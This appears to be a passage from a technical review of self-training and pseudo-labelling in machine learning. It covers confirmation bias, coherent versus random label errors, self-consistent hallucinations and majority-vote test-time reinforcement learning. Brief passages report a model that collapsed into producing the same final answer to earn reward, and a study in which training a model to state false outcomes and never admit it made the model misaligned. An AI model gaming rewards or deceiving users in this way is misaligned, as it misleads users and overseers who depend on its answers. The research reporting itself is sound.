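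Noisy Student avoids some of this danger because its first teacher has finished training on over a million clean labels, and each student normally starts from random parameters. When Xie and colleagues instead started a student from its teacher's parameters, it got stuck at the teacher's accuracy of 86.4%, while a student trained from scratch reached 86.9%.

Longer training between relabellings can make confirmation bias worse. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) compared 3, 10 and 50 passes through the data between relabellings in a system that labels emotion and emphasis in speech. With 50 passes, the F1 score of the pseudo-labels for emphasis fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 in one test. Ten passes gave the most reliable results. This fits the finding that networks tend to learn shared patterns before individual mistakes, since fewer passes leave less time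 to learn the mistakes.

### Filtering by confidence

Most methods respond to confirmation bias by discarding low-confidence labels. FixMatch uses one fixed confidence threshold, FlexMatch adapts the threshold to each class, and FreeMatch adjusts it during training (*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2026). Filtering often works, but *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) calls its theoretical justification heuristic. *C-Score* (2026) points out that filtering assumes confident predictions are also valid.

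That assumption suits random errors better than systematic ones. Suppose all of the phone company's 1,000 messages come from customers who mean to leave, and the teacher's labels divide as follows:

| Messages | Right and confident | Right and unsure | Wrong and confident | Wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 890 in standard German | 740 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 110 in dialect | 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 |

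Removing the unsure labels lowers the overall error rate from 20% to 6.3%, since 50 of the remaining 790 labels are wrong. But among the dialect messages, where the correct label led by 60 to 50, the filter removes all 60 correct examples. A student that treats the dialect messages alike would have corrected all 50 mistakes without the filter, but will now copy them and perform worse for these customers.

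Confidence is more useful for finding images that belong to no class, which is the main purpose of the filter in Noisy Student. When Xie and colleagues trained on low-confidence images, hard labels could reduce accuracy, but soft labels did not. Filtering doesn't guarantee an improvement, either. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model lost accuracy by training on its own majority answers, even though the researchers kept only those above a confidence threshold.

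### What happens over many rounds

Random error and systematic error can move in opposite directions over repeated rounds of self-training. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses linear regression with more features than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns only from its predecessor's answers to new inputs.

In their simplest case, all of the truth lies in one direction of the data, whose variance is *s* times that of any other. Let *r*² be the squared size of the true coefficients and τ the number of features per example, minus one. After *t* rounds of self-training, the systematic part of the squared error is

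*r*² *s* [1 − (*s*/(*s* + τ))^(*t* + 1)]².

It grows because each new sample of inputs misses a little of the true direction, so the student loses part of the correct rule. This systematic error develops during self-training and needn't come from any false belief of the first teacher. Meanwhile, each round divides the existing random error by 1 + τ and adds a small amount of new error. With *s* = 25, *r*² = 1, τ = 1 and label noise of variance 4, the formulas give these rounded values:

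| Rounds of self-training | Systematic error | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The best model comes after three rounds. Shrinkage produced a similar rise and fall when self-distillation reused the same inputs, but here there is no explicit penalty. Wu and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the best stopping point from the original noisy labels. In their experiments with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the error fell and then rose at a moderate noise level, but fell for longer at a high noise level.

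A false pattern in the pseudo-labels can survive even when the student is reset before each round. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures in medical images over several rounds. The early rounds removed many obvious errors, but then progress stopped, and the remaining errors appeared in the same places every round. The researchers had reset the model each time, so the errors must have passed from one model to the next through the labels.

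*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies such an error under controlled conditions. The researchers trained small language models on sums of three to seven digits, then had them create labels for longer sums by splitting each number into blocks, adding the blocks and joining the answers. Even when the block sums are right, joining them causes the same kind of mistake whenever a digit carries from one block to the next. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, so the label is 33105 instead of 3405. Models trained on these labels improved at first and then got worse.

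When the researchers removed every sum with a carry between blocks, the models kept improving. Unlike a confidence threshold, this filter targeted an error whose cause the researchers knew. The models also learned to solve new sums with carries between blocks, perhaps because they had seen carries within blocks.

The same remedy failed on a task with no comparable examples to learn from. The models had to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. The researchers labeled long strings by joining two shorter ones and keeping the longer of their two runs. This label is too low when the longest run crosses the join. For example, 01111 followed by 11200 is labeled 4 instead of 6. Filtering out these cases removed the wrong labels but did not supply correct ones. When a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either part, accuracy was close to zero with or without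 the filter.

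## Consistent false rules in a training corpus

The models got worse after training on the long sums, whose faulty labels followed a rule, but they never saw correct answers to those sums. Krestnikov gave models a right and a wrong answer to every problem, equally often, and varied only whether the wrong answers followed a rule.

### Every problem solved twice

Each training set contained 5,000 mathematics problems of four types: multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Every problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The models had between 3.5 and 86 million parameters and a design similar to GPT-2's. They started from random weights and were trained only on these problems and solutions, so unlike the students in weak-to-strong training, they had no earlier knowledge that could help correct a predictable error.

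One problem was to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which gives 2*x* + 15. In the version with random errors, one step of the wrong solution contained an arbitrary mistake, so the answer might be 2*x* + 11. In the version with coherent errors, the same false rule produced the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type. For example, a rule that multiplies only the first term in a bracket turns 3(2*x* + 5) into 6*x* + 5, which gives the answer 2*x* + 5.

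### How a model with no preference can seem to have one

The first version of the paper measured *pair accuracy*, the share of problems for which the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to one particular wrong answer. This is a fair test when a problem has only one possible wrong answer, but misleading when it has many.

Suppose half of the solutions to some kind of problem are right, and the wrong half is spread evenly over ten different answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 and each wrong answer 0.05. The right answer is more probable than each wrong one, so pair accuracy is 100%, although right and wrong answers have the same total probability. If only 20% of the solutions were right, each wrong answer would have a probability of 0.08, and pair accuracy would still be 100%. If half were right and a single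 false rule produced the other half, both answers would have a probability of 0.50, and pair accuracy would be about 50%. Pair accuracy can therefore differ greatly between random and coherent errors even if the model only reproduces the training frequencies in both cases.

The current version replaces it with what Krestnikov calls the *aggregate share*:

P(right answer) / [P(right answer) + Σ P(wrong answer)].

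The sum covers every wrong answer the error-generating program could have written for that problem. In the example with ten wrong answers, the share is 0.50/(0.50 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. Because every problem appears once with each kind of solution, 50% is also the null value, the score of a model that has learned the mathematics and gives both kinds equal total probability.

These are the results for random errors in the training set that gives both answers to every problem:

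| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

The largest model favours the right answer by 9 percentage points over the null value, compared with the 37 points that pair accuracy suggested. The smaller models' low shares don't show that they favoured wrong answers, because a model that can't do the arithmetic spreads its probability over many wrong answers, and the aggregate share counts all of them. In a calibration test on models that had seen no wrong answers, the share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and 64.1% at 3.5 million. A share above 50% is therefore good evidence that a model prefers the truth, but a lower share may only reflect a lack of skill.

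Krestnikov also trained models on a set in which each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution. For these models, the share against random errors was 50.2% for the smallest and between 57.6% and 59.4% for the other three.

### Against one false rule

When the wrong answers followed one false rule, the right answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four sizes. Most of this slight apparent preference for the false rule comes from the length of the answers. A model calculates the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive characters, so shorter answers tend to get higher probabilities. The false rules tended to produce shorter answers, by 0.58 characters on average. Among problems whose two answers had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. In the training set where each problem appeared once, it was between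 49.3% and 49.9%. The models had learned both rules and gave them nearly equal weight.

The difference also appeared when the models wrote solutions, choosing the most probable character at each step. At 86 million parameters, a model trained with random errors solved about 53% of 500 test problems, and one trained with coherent errors solved about 36%. The gap was 10 percentage points for the smallest models. These scores avoid the problem with pair accuracy because the marking program checks only whether the answer is right. Neither model could do multi-step arithmetic, so the whole difference came from the other three problem types. In factoring, for example, the model trained with random errors scored 70.4% and the one trained with coherent errors scored 38.3%.

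Most of this follows from the averaging argument. When half the answers are wrong, a single repeated false answer ties with the right one, but random errors are split among several answers, so the right one is still the most common. The argument doesn't explain why the right answer's share rose to 59% in the largest model, since a model that had fully learned these data would be at 50%. The extra 9 points may arise because the model learned the correct rules better than it memorised the individual mistakes, as image classifiers do early in training.

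### When wrong answers are in the majority

If right and coherent wrong answers tie at equal frequency, a small change in frequency should decide between them. Krestnikov tested this with the smallest model. Each problem had only one possible wrong answer, so pair accuracy is a fair measure here:

| Share of solutions that followed the false rule | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47.2% |
| 60% | 27.8% |
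| 70% | 14.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% |

With random errors, the right answer could be heavily outnumbered. The 86-million-parameter model saw one, two or four random wrong solutions for every correct one:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected with no preference | Actual share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

In the last row, the remaining 64% was spread over about eight wrong answers, or roughly 8% each. A student that gives its most probable answer would therefore usually be right, even though 80% of its training solutions were wrong. If the errors followed a coherent rule, the student would already be wrong on most problems when 60% of its training solutions were wrong.

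### Is compression the reason?

Krestnikov originally explained the preference for truth by compression. A text to which a model gives probability *p* can be stored in −log₂ *p* bits, so a model trained to predict text also learns to compress it. A correct rule is short and covers thousands of answers. Random errors follow no such rule, so the model has to store each one separately. If a problem has 18 equally likely wrong answers, recording which one appeared takes log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, and 5,000 such errors take about 21,000 bits. A single false rule removes the need to store errors separately, because it determines every wrong answer. On this account, training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress, which is the correct set only when the errors follow no simple rule.

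This predicts an intermediate case. Suppose there are *N* false rules for each type of problem and chance decides which one applies. Each rule is short, but recording the choice takes log₂ *N* bits per wrong answer: one bit for two rules and 3.3 bits for ten. The right answer should gain as *N* grows. The paper's first version reported exactly this, and called the jump between one rule and two its most revealing result. The aggregate share, measured later on the same 3.5-million-parameter models, shows no such gain:

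| False rules per type of problem | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The second rule halved the first one's probability but did not reduce the right answer's. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that competing false rules restore a preference for truth. The later fall in the share may again reflect the small model's limited skill, since there are more wrong answers to count.

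The rise in pair accuracy still matters for a student that gives only its most probable answer. If the right answer has a probability of 48% and two false rules have 26% each, the student answers correctly. Competing false rules can therefore help a student without making it favour the truth, because they split the probability that a single false rule would receive.

A second test of the compression account used four training sets in which the system of wrong answers took progressively longer to describe. The right answer's share should have risen from set to set, but at 86 million parameters, where the measure is nearly unbiased, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Krestnikov therefore also gave up the idea that the preference for right answers grows gradually as the errors become more complex, and now offers compression only as one interpretation of the contrast between random errors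 and a single rule.

The 55.6% is an exception to that contrast, because it comes from a set with just one false rule. The right answer beat this rule at every model size, with shares of 62.6%, 63.0%, 57.5% and 55.6% from smallest to largest, so a consistent false rule doesn't always tie with the correct one. The lead may be smaller in the two largest models because the false rule is harder for small models to learn than the correct one.

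An earlier version of the paper tested whether evidence against a false rule would weaken it. Some false solutions ended with an observation that contradicted them, such as a count of 50 items after a prediction of 40. Pair accuracy stayed at about 49%. The false rule always missed by a regular amount, so the models could learn the discrepancy as one more rule. Giving a different excuse for each failed prediction didn't raise pair accuracy either. Problems that tied the false rule to a check in another area of mathematics raised it to 70.9% in the smallest model and 60.5% in the largest, but nobody has measured the aggregate share for these problems.

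### Making the choice of error predictable

The most informative experiment varies how wrong answers are selected for the training data while keeping the set of possible wrong answers nearly fixed. The wrong answer to *a* × *b* is the true product plus one of ten fixed offsets, selected using a number calculated from the problem. If the offset for 12 × 7 is 6, for example, the wrong answer is always 90. A model that learns how the problem determines the offset can predict the error on new problems.

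The models trained on about 500,000 solutions, half of them wrong, and Krestnikov tested them on roughly 2,500 new problems. With random errors, the right answer's share was 56.8% in a model with 418 million parameters and 54.9% in one with 474 million. With the predictable offset, the share fell below 50%, even in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. When the choice depended on two or three digits instead of one, the models learned it less well and the share rose to about 50%.

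In a further version, a hash function chose the wrong answer. A hash always gives the same output for the same problem, but the model could not calculate the output for a new one. Although these errors were fixed in advance, they had almost the same effect as random ones. The shares differed by half a percentage point at 474 million parameters and by at most 1.2 points in models of up to 86 million. This supports defining an error as random when the student cannot predict it.

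The fall below 50% is harder to interpret. The two training sets came from the same program but contained different problems, so one group of models may have learned more mathematics than the other. The share can also fall because a model has become less sure of the right answer, without favouring the false one. The right answer still had 64% to 72% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer the table had picked, so a student choosing between those two would usually have been right. A predictable choice also takes less space to store, so the experiment can't separate predictability from compression. Krestnikov suggests repeating it with identical problems and recording the probabilities, not only their ratios.

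### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov tested whether the contrast extends to ordinary text by using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with some names replaced, either at random or by a fixed scheme that always turned "France" into "Japan". In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov reported a pair accuracy of about 71% for random replacements and 46% for the fixed scheme, and presented the difference as the same effect as in mathematics.

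The 71% can't be interpreted because any of thousands of names could replace a given one, so even a model with no preference for the truth could have a pair accuracy near 100%. The aggregate share doesn't solve this problem. Paragraphs with a single name to replace had an average of 2,764 possible wrong versions. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the true version only 1.7% to 5.6% of the total probability, while an ideal model would give it nearly all.

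The result for the fixed scheme is more useful because each paragraph has only one false version. Pair accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7%, so the models didn't favour the true names. A check on paragraphs with one name and equally long versions gave an average share of 52.4%, but only 25 paragraphs qualified. These models were also trained only on the altered paragraphs. In training data from the whole web, "France" would appear in many unaltered texts, and the true name would be far more common.

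The same caution applies to the mathematics. The preference against random errors depends on the model's size and design. At about 413 million parameters, a GPT-2-type network was close to 50% on new problems, while one with the newer Qwen3 design was clearly above 50%. Real-world false beliefs are also less tidy than a rule for expanding brackets, and Krestnikov hasn't tested competing systems of belief about the world.

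### Other experiments with contradictory data

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked inside models that had learned two incompatible facts. They further trained four language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of invented people. Of these people, 1,000 had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as the university, and another 1,000 had only one. The researchers then read off the answer each layer would give. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell steadily up to layer 40, whether or not the training data had contained the second biography. After that, the model trained on one version of each fact became almost certain, while the model trained on two became less certain again.

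The models had kept both claims, much as Krestnikov's models gave nearly equal weight to two rules. Pham and colleagues found no general component that resolves such conflicts. Copying the activity of one attention layer from the model without contradictions changed GPT-2 XL's answer in only about 21% of cases. The people were invented, so neither version was true, and the experiment covers only what happens when two equally common claims conflict.

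Models can sometimes use the surrounding text to predict when a false statement is likely. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) examined a collection of news articles in which annotators had judged whether each mentioned event happened. About 2.1% of the clear judgments were "false". Two events from the same article were both judged false 0.09% of the time, roughly twice as often as expected if false statements occurred independently.

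Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a very small model on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. It first memorised the correct facts. Later it developed an internal signal that separated true first statements from false ones, and it became less confident about the second statement after a false one. This can reduce the prediction loss by at most one bit per pair, when half of the pairs are false. A student may therefore learn which sources make random errors and rely less on their other statements. However, "true" here means only the most common answer for a subject in training, so a falsehood repeated more often than the fact would count as true. The researchers didn't test a source whose false statements all follow one rule.

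Two studies of reasoning tasks also trained models on partly wrong data. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) added noise to the second step of two-step problems. The models still learned to combine the steps in new ways, though less well as the noise increased, and the damage was mostly confined to the part of the network that handled the second step. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small models on the models' own answers to steadily harder problems. This worked without filtering for copying strings and for addition with the digits in reverse order, and a model that started with sums of up to 16 digits learned to add 100-digit numbers. For multiplication and mazes, errors built up from round to round until training failed, unless the researchers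 filtered the answers by length or majority vote.

In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that OpenAI's gpt-4o repeated its mistakes when they reworded a question or translated it into another language. But when they asked for something substantially different that relied on the same information, its answers were often inconsistent with the original mistake. A teacher like this doesn't extend a mistake to everything that would follow from it, so its labels are probably less orderly than Krestnikov's coherent errors.

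## False facts stated with confidence every time

A mistake unconnected to anything else can be the hardest to correct. If a teacher gets a minor poet's birthday wrong, other poets' birthdays give the student no reason to doubt it. The student can correct the mistake only from other statements of that poet's birthday or from what it already knows.

### Facts that follow from no rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call such facts *arbitrary*, meaning that the correct answer to each question is drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. A birthday has 365 possible answers, and knowing a million birthdays would not help a student predict another. Self-distillation and Noisy Student correct a label using similar inputs with correct labels. For an arbitrary fact, the only similar inputs are other wordings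 of the same question, and the teacher may get those wrong too.

Arbitrary facts also help explain why teachers make false statements. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess it or admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, a method dating back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. When 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors. This result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the text.

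Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark every answer simply right or wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

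A model's guesses often vary. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if the date was known, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. A student model can recover from varied errors like these much more easily than from the same wrong date given every time.

### One date in twenty documents

Suppose a teacher writes 20 short biographies of the poet and a student trains on all of them. In one case, the teacher gives the true birthday with probability 0.25 and otherwise names one of the other 364 dates at random. On average, five biographies contain the true date, and the other 15 rarely agree with one another. The true date is the single most common one about 95% of the time, so a student that gives its most probable answer will usually be right, even though about three quarters of the biographies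 are wrong. With only one biography, it would be right 25% of the time.

In the other case, the teacher gives the same wrong date in all 20 biographies. The student learns that date, and another 2,000 biographies from the same teacher would only reinforce it. Other sources would have to give the true date at least 21 times to outnumber the teacher's 20 errors.

### Larger models repeat their errors as often as smaller ones

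Tan and colleagues measured how common these repeated errors are. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion, on science questions (SciQ) and general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA). They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 extra answers, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, repeated it, and as inconsistent otherwise. Llama 3.1 70B judged which answers were correct, and a manual check of 300 judgments found one disagreement.

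Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Switching to a larger teacher will therefore reduce the number of wrong labels overall, but perhaps not the number of self-consistent errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

Nobody has established why models confidently repeat the same false facts. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned common misconceptions from their training data, or biases from later training, but they didn't test either explanation. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also connects the problem with later training. In models trained to follow instructions, more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted when the researchers sampled ten new answers.

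Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector. The score below is the probability that a detector finds a random wrong answer more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is what guessing gives. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| What the detector uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
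| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Variety of meanings among several sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| The model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Its activations and those of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The drop to 0.46 is partly a result of the researchers selecting these errors for their lack of variety. The other drops are more informative. Even a *probe*, a small network trained to spot errors from the model's activations, did much worse on self-consistent errors. Its score on them fell further, to 0.73, when the researchers trained it on general-knowledge questions and tested it on science questions. A probe also needs training examples with clean labels.

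For the method in the last row, Tan and colleagues gave the question and answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's activations, and combined the two probes' outputs. When they checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a second model with only 3 billion parameters raised the score from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845, and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the original model's activations.

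A second model helps because it often doesn't make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That comparison favours the method, since the second model is five times as large and probably makes fewer factual errors. Two equally capable teachers may share more errors. Still, if a different model had written half of the 20 biographies and gave the poet's correct birthday, the company would at least see two different dates.

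### Asking the same teacher again

Common methods for cleaning a teacher's labels use agreement among its own answers. Suppose a teacher is asked for 1,000 birthdays. It always gives the right date for 600 of them. For another 300, it gives the right date 30% of the time and a random one otherwise. For each of the remaining 100, it gives the same wrong date every time.

| Method | Correct | Wrong, varying | Wrong, always the same |
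|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per birthday | 690 | 210 | 100 |
| Most common of 20 answers | about 895 | about 5 | 100 |
| Keep a date only if at least half of 20 answers agree | about 614 | 0 | 100 |

Voting lowers the error rate from 31% to about 10.5%, and the filter lowers it to 14% but discards more than a quarter of the birthdays. Neither removes any of the repeated errors, and a stricter filter wouldn't either, because the teacher gives each of the 100 false dates every time it is asked. If the company required complete agreement, it would keep those 100 dates along with the 600 the teacher knows.

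*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which popularised voting among a model's answers, reasonably suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. But high agreement isn't necessarily a sign of truth. *The Alignment Paradox* found that among answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement separated right from wrong barely better than chance, with scores of 0.535 and 0.516 for two models.

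Voting can also make wrong answers more common. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote among 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on most hard science problems. The researchers could not tell from a few samples which problems to vote on, whether they used agreement between the answers or the model's uncertainty about its words.

Letting the model reason before it answers makes this worse in one respect. Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. In 280 tests, no method of weighting the votes by confidence reliably beat a plain majority vote.

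### Training on the majority answer

If a model trains on its own most common answers, it is both teacher and student. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tried this with Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. For each training question, the model wrote 32 solutions, and the researchers kept those that ended in the most common answer and fine-tuned the model on them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these were the results:

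| | One answer | Vote among several answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| After self-training | 73.5% | 82.1% |

After training, a single answer from the student was almost as accurate as a vote had been before, as one would expect if the student learned its own majority answers. A new vote among the trained student's answers was more accurate still. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the majority answer could be wrong, but found that fewer solutions usually reached it when it was, so the model's errors on these problems were mostly inconsistent.

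*Test-time reinforcement learning* repeats this process continually on the test questions themselves. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, another set of competition problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although five other models improved on it by 1 to 5 points.

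The gains on AIME are surprising because only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start, but Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 7, and the model answers "12" ten times, "7" six times, and gives scattered other wrong answers 48 times. The label is "12", so the ten matching answers wrongly earn a reward and the six correct ones earn nothing. The other 48 rightly earn nothing, so 75% of the rewards are correct. If the model had instead answered "12" 58 times and "7" six times, every reward would be wrong.

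If all 64 answers were "12", they would all earn the same reward. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, so the model would learn nothing from these answers and the error would remain.

Even with scattered errors, training encourages only the answer "12" on this problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training to completion with a fixed label would multiply the odds of the majority answer by *e*^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, three such rounds would raise an answer's probability from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, the model converges on it, whether or not it is correct.

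He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer. But training it on each of six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong taught it to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Reasoning skills can transfer between mathematics problems, which may explain how a model improves despite many false labels, whereas a false birthday gives it no comparable skill to learn.

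### When the majority is wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong majority label. For a question with two possible answers, let *B* be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the probability that a vote among *m* samples misses the more probable answer. The label is then wrong with probability

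*B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*.

*V* shrinks exponentially as *m* grows, but *B* doesn't depend on *m*. Without outside information, a company can't generally tell whether *B* is 0 or 1.

They also ran test-time reinforcement learning on several models for a fixed amount of training. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, of which they used the mathematics questions:

| Model | MATH-500, before → after | MMLU-Pro mathematics, before → after |
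|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → training collapsed |

Initial accuracy alone doesn't explain these differences, because Llama improved from 40.3% on one test and collapsed from 43.5% on the other. The format may matter, since a multiple-choice question has few wrong options and samples are more likely to agree on the same one. Wang and colleagues developed a method that changes the model less when the vote is split. With it, the smallest Qwen model ended at 45.3% on MMLU-Pro instead of 10.9%. The method makes training more stable, but by their own analysis it can't identify a wrong answer that most samples agree on.

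*Mirage or Method?* (2025), an earlier critique, found large gains only on tasks that already suited the model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 21 and 28 points on two tests but rose only from 1.5% to 1.8% on a third.

Training for too long can destroy the connection between the question and the answer, creating a self-consistent error that the model didn't have before. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that majority rewards worked about as well as correct labels early in training. On a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees agreement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then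 gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, and earned full reward both times.

Average accuracy can hide damage to individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each problem through training. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The average still rose because the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the majority answer was still changing from step to step, and 3.3% once the majority answer had settled. On problems the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer had often won the majority vote early in training.

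Lin and colleagues therefore reduce the rewards while the majority is unstable and give small rewards to common minority answers. This raised Llama's average accuracy over four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%. The method can preserve a correct answer that appears in some samples, but a self-consistent error leaves no minority answer to reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority label only when one answer clearly dominates, which mainly excludes scattered errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an outside tool. This can expose a unanimous mistake because the tool's result doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. Running a program can be enough to check a calculation, but a fact such as a birthday has to be looked up.

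### When the student already knows better

A student's prior training is the other possible source of correction. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make errors on frequently mentioned facts, such as Einstein's birthday. If the correct date appeared many times in a student's training data, that should help it reject a teacher's false one. But a teacher is most likely to be wrong about rarely mentioned facts, and a student trained on similar text probably hasn't learned those either.

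How much resistance is reasonable depends on whether the false statements are independent. Suppose the student initially considers the true birthday a million times as likely as a particular false one. It assumes that each biography is right 90% of the time and otherwise gives a random wrong date. One biography with the false date then favours that date by a factor of

0.9 / (0.1/364) ≈ 3,300,

which isn't enough to change the student's mind. Two independent biographies with the same false date favour it by a factor of nearly 11 million, which is. Random errors would hardly ever agree on one date out of 364. But if both biographies come from a teacher that always repeats its errors, the second adds no evidence, and the student should keep its original belief. Ordinary training doesn't make this adjustment, since it treats each document as a separate example.

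Experiments suggest that models resist false facts more when they have stronger knowledge to the contrary. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of the prompt, and measured how strongly their internal activations registered a statement as false. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, the more strongly a fact registered as false, the less often the model stood by it when a user objected. But training can weaken this falsehood signal. In another of the paper's models, the signal was almost the same for false facts in the marked section (0.013) as for true ones (0.010), whereas the original model had clearly distinguished false statements.

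A student may also learn to repeat a false answer without losing the true one. Du and colleagues' arithmetic model still computed many correct digits internally after memorising wrong answers. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) studied 12 recent events for which a model strongly preferred the true outcome. One set of training data contained instructions to answer with a false outcome and never admit that it was false. Another described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. Training on the instructions alone made the model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers did not intend. Training on the coherent story affected it to a different degree. A false label may therefore cause harm beyond the fact in question.

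A student model that rejected every statement contradicting what it had learned would reject errors, but also true updates, such as the news that a company had changed its chief executive. *Knowingly Wrong* points out that a true update about a recent event looks just like a false statement to a model that learned the old facts.

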